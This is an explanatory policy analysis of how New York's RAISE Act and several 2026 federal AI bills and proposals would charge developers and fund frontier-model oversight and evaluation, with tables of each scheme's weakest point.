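A developer that fails to pay on time faces a penalty equal to the assessment it owes. If the penalty is added to the debt, a developer that owes $1 million must pay $2 million. If it only recovers the debt, paying late costs nothing extra. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is negligible for any company able to train a frontier model. The ban on operating in the state without paying is a much stronger deterrent if the state is willing to enforce it.

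### What New York did with insurers' money

Insurers in New York have paid for their own regulation through similar assessments for decades. The state divides the cost among them according to the premiums they collect. It has also used its budget to send part of the money to other agencies, for purposes including public health programmes such as immunisation. Vaccination is not an operating cost of an insurance regulator, though supporters could argue that it reduces medical claims.

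An insurers' association and several companies sued, arguing that the charges amounted to an unlawful tax. A state appeals court ruled against them in *New York Insurance Association v. State of New York* (2016). The legislature had already made the practice easier to defend. When it merged the insurance and banking departments in 2011, it let the new department charge insurers for any expense that the old insurance department could have charged them for in the 2009–10 budget year. As a result, the law treated the earlier kinds of diversion as operating costs.

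AI developers would have a better argument than the insurers did. Section 1428 limits the assessment to the cost of administering one article of state law, which clearly wouldn't cover a vaccination programme. But a later budget act could override that limit, and the state's long record of spending its 911 surcharge on other things suggests that legislators might do so. The sums would probably be small at first, perhaps a few million dollars a year, so diverting part of them would hardly be worth a fight with some of the richest companies in the world. Legislators would be more tempted if they later used the same assessment to fund expensive duties, such as testing.

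### The FRONTIER Act's fee for a register

The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a register like New York's. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Large developers would file nearly the same disclosure statement as in New York, but every year instead of every two, and would face a penalty of $10,000 a day for failing to file or pay.

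The federal fee would be much narrower than New York's, which recovers the cost of administering the state's whole article on frontier AI. It would cover only the cost of "administering this subsection", which just creates the register. Keeping a list of companies, owners and telephone numbers is cheap. If two officials did it at IFP's rate of $350,000 each, the total would be $700,000 a year, or less than $60,000 each if split among a dozen developers.

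The bill does not name an account for the fee or let the Commerce Department keep it. Under the general rule for federal fees, the money would go to the Treasury, and the department would need an appropriation even to maintain the register.

No other section contains a fee, a fund or an appropriation, although the bill would give the government a lot of work. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would have 180 days to write rules for developers' safety plans and for licensing IVOs. The under secretary would then license the IVOs and review all of the developers' incident reports. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If the developer asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to hold it and reach a decision within 30 days.

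The secretary would also have to prepare a technical assessment before formally finding that a model was that dangerous, but only if the department had published methods for such an assessment. A department with no money for assessments could avoid the duty by not publishing any methods.

### Evaluation that developers buy for themselves

The FRONTIER Act would fund evaluation by requiring developers to buy it. The duties would depend on a company's size, measured over the previous three years.

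| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Revenue over three years | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development over three years | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| What it must buy | A yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety plan | The audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed IVO of whether the plan and safeguards are adequate |

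The IVO would report at least every six months, and its work would also cover models that the developer kept for internal use. Congress could not sweep this money or hold it back, because the developer would pay the evaluator directly. Of the arrangements in these texts, this one best protects evaluation spending from the government.

The bill gives evaluators much less protection from the developers, who would choose and pay them, as banks chose and paid their rating agencies before 2008. It forbids a developer to make an auditor's pay depend on the result, but this ban applies to the yearly audit, not to the IVO's assessment. For the assessment, the under secretary's conflict-of-interest rules would have to prevent such arrangements. To get a licence, an IVO must also show that it is independent of the AI industry, yet it might earn nearly all of its income from a few AI companies.

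Some clauses would limit the developers' influence. The IVO would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold an unfavorable one. The under secretary could order an extra assessment to check a finding. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on the number of licensed IVOs, their capacity and their independence from the industry, so Congress would learn if the same few firms won all the work.

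The under secretary could also change who has to pay by raising the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, though the bill gives no power to lower them. An official who wanted fewer assessments could therefore exempt companies by regulation, but would have to argue that their activities did not present catastrophic risk. A levy that used the bill's definitions would have the same weakness.

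California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed a similar market. The state would have recognised private verification bodies, and developers seeking voluntary certification would have dealt with them directly. The money for assessments would also have stayed out of the state budget and under the developers' control.

### What federal law could do to New York's assessment

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act could have ended New York's assessment without mentioning it. The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. New York charges developers only for the cost of administering their obligations, so if federal law cancelled those obligations, the department would have little to charge for. New York could argue that obligations already in force are not new, and a court would have to decide.

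Trahan has since changed her approach. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that her outline of 19 November would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month and that Trahan may go ahead without him. She had not released the full text, so the fee for the register could still change.

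LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the original as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, along with every other federal bill described here that has not become law. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress. With 56 seats in the Senate, they could pass a tax through budget reconciliation, but an ordinary funding law would need some Republican votes. Either would need the president's signature.

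### Permission to spend $100 million

Seven weeks before the FRONTIER Act, Obernolte and Trahan released a nearly 270-page draft of a much broader bill, the Great American AI Act. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, the draft would establish CAISI in statute for the first time and authorize $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029.

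Rep. Trahan's office (2026) calls that "an order of magnitude" more than CAISI's current appropriation of $15 million. This description is accurate only without the loan, since $100 million is less than seven times $15 million.

The draft would not charge developers, and the appropriations committees would still decide how much general revenue CAISI received. If Congress passed the draft and then appropriated $10 million for 2027, nobody would have diverted the other $90 million it had authorized, because no account ever held that money, and nobody could sue to recover it. An authorization does help a little, since supporters can cite it when the committees write the yearly spending bills.

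The $100 million would pay for CAISI to write voluntary guidelines and standards and monitor progress in AI, as well as evaluate systems. If CAISI divided the money in the same proportions as IFP's budget, about $74 million would go to building and running evaluations. The draft would let CAISI pay technical experts more than the normal federal pay scale allows, which might matter as much as the money.

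In return, the draft would replace state rules on frontier models. Trahan's office says the draft would turn the leading state safety laws into federal ones, naming California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. New York's assessment would again be at risk. Losing it would spare developers a small charge, while the draft would give CAISI only the possibility of a bigger budget.

### Sanders's fund of company shares

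The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders, would raise far more than any evaluator needs. It would require a company with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI to issue enough new shares to give the Treasury half of the company. A company with a billion shares would issue a billion more. If it later issued 100 million shares to its staff, it would owe the Treasury another 100 million.

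The shares would go into a Treasury trust fund under a seven-member commission. Commissioners would serve five-year terms, could not own shares in the companies, and could not have worked for them in the previous two years. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. These are stronger safeguards than CAISI's director has.

The bill's safeguards protect the fund's shares better than its spending. Congress could appropriate up to 5% of the fund's average value each year, after administrative costs, but it would have to vote for the money every time. It would also have to vote before knowing the limit, because the 5% applies to the fund's average value during the same fiscal year, which nobody can calculate until the year ends.

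The fund could also lack the cash to distribute its full yearly limit. If it held $1 trillion of shares, the limit would be $50 billion, but dividends of 0.5% would bring in only $5 billion. Under the bill, no distribution shall require the sale of shares, so the commission could refuse to sell any to supply the other $45 billion.

The bill allows spending on direct payments to Americans and on a decent standard of living, including health care, education, housing and a healthy environment. These cover much of what the federal government already pays for. Congress could put the whole draw into an existing health programme and cut that programme's general funding by the same amount without breaking the law, because the bill sets no baseline to prevent this.

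Its findings cite Alaska's oil fund as a model. They also list the fund's yearly payments to residents, which were $3,284 in 2022 and $1,312, $1,702 and $1,000 in the next three years. The payments vary partly because legislators vote on the fund's earnings each year.

Evaluation is not one of the permitted uses. The commission could still promote testing when it votes the Treasury's shares, because public safety would be one of its goals. For example, it could press a company's board to hire better evaluators. But the government would own half of each company that its evaluators test, which would give it the same conflict of interest as an endowment that held developers' shares.

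The commission would publish its votes every quarter. The Treasury would report each year on the fund's finances, as the tax code already requires for the highway and harbour funds. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) shows that the bill has been in committee since its introduction on 18 June 2026.

### Casar's tax for jobs

Under Representative Greg Casar's proposal, tax rates on tokens or AI revenue would rise automatically with unemployment, so legislators could not hold the tax down by failing to act, as they have with the petrol tax.

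*Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Casar's office, says the new Work Protection Administration would spend the revenue on grants to states, cities, tribes, non-profits, unions and schools to create jobs in fields such as housing, infrastructure, and child and elder care. The office's summary includes no money for testing AI.

PolicyRisk's bill summary, *HR10044*, describes a trust fund that could spend up to 20% of its money each year on existing federal job-training programmes. The administration's director would report on grants and jobs within a year of the first award and annually after that. Of these proposals, only this one includes a regular report on what the money paid for, though readers could not tell from a count of jobs whether the jobs were new.

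The fund's main weakness would be that recipients could use grants to replace their own spending. A city might pay 100 child-care workers from its own taxes, win a grant for 100 jobs, move its existing workers onto the grant and spend the savings on something else. The director could truthfully report 100 jobs, although the city employed no more people than before. Federal job grants in the 1970s raised the same concern. The bill could reduce the problem by requiring each recipient to keep its own payroll at the previous year's level.

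Evaluators could not rely on this tax even if Congress added evaluation to its permitted uses. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, points out that the tax would raise little if AI does not replace millions of workers. A model that puts no one out of work would still need testing, because it might help someone build a weapon.

### Kelly's AI Horizon Fund

*AI for America*, a policy roadmap, not a bill, from Senator Mark Kelly's office, comes nearest to naming evaluation as a use for industry's money. It suggests that trusted bodies should attack AI products before release to find their weaknesses, and that these bodies could include "government agencies supported by the AI Horizon Fund". It mentions the national laboratories and public safety agencies as candidates.

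Kelly's proposed federal trust fund would also have the strongest protection from yearly votes, because it would pay out through mandatory spending, outside the annual appropriations process. This is in effect a standing appropriation, the change that nearly doubled yearly spending from the conservation fund. The roadmap also calls for rules to insulate the fund from short-term political and business pressure.

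But it reserves no share for testing, which would have to compete for money with six recommendations on workers and eight on infrastructure. Retraining programmes and power grids have supporters in every state, who could easily outvote a handful of evaluators. One per cent of a $10 billion fund would be $100 million, the yearly sum in the Great American AI Act draft, so reserving a small share would help testing greatly while barely affecting the fund's other purposes.

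Kelly has not decided what to base the charge on. The roadmap mentions companies' use of power, water and land, profits from AI advertising tools, and windfall revenue from AI. It also suggests starting the fund with money from federal programmes that are no longer useful. That would be an odd start for a dedicated fund, since its first deposit would be money Congress had set aside for something else.

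### The weakest point of each

The funding clauses in New York's law, the FRONTIER Act and Sanders's bill contain no maintenance-of-effort rule, and they give nobody a right to sue when oversight money goes unspent. They do provide for lawsuits against developers that fail to file, pay or cooperate. Developers could also challenge what they are charged, as the insurers did in New York.

The last column of the table gives the easiest way to take the money or keep it from its purpose.

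| Law or proposal | What it charges | Who sets the amount | Who releases the money | Reserved for evaluation | Easiest way to take it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | A share of oversight costs | The state's financial services department | The state legislature | Nothing | Charge other agencies' work to developers, as the state did with insurers |
| FRONTIER Act, register fee | A fee on large developers | The under secretary | Congress | Nothing | Leave the fee in the Treasury and appropriate nothing |
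| FRONTIER Act, required assessments | The evaluator's bill | The developer and the evaluator | The developer | All of it, but outside government | Hire a lenient evaluator |
| Great American AI Act draft | Nothing | Congress | Congress | Nothing separate within CAISI's $100 million | Appropriate less than the law permits |
| Sanders's wealth fund | Half of each company's shares | Fixed in the bill | Congress | Nothing | Replace general spending on health or housing |
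| Casar's token tax | Tokens or AI revenue | Fixed rates that rise with unemployment | The new jobs administration, through grants | Nothing in the sponsors' summary | Use grants to pay existing local staff |
| Kelly's AI Horizon Fund | Undecided | Undecided | Automatic payments | A possible use, with no share | Spend it all on the other permitted uses |
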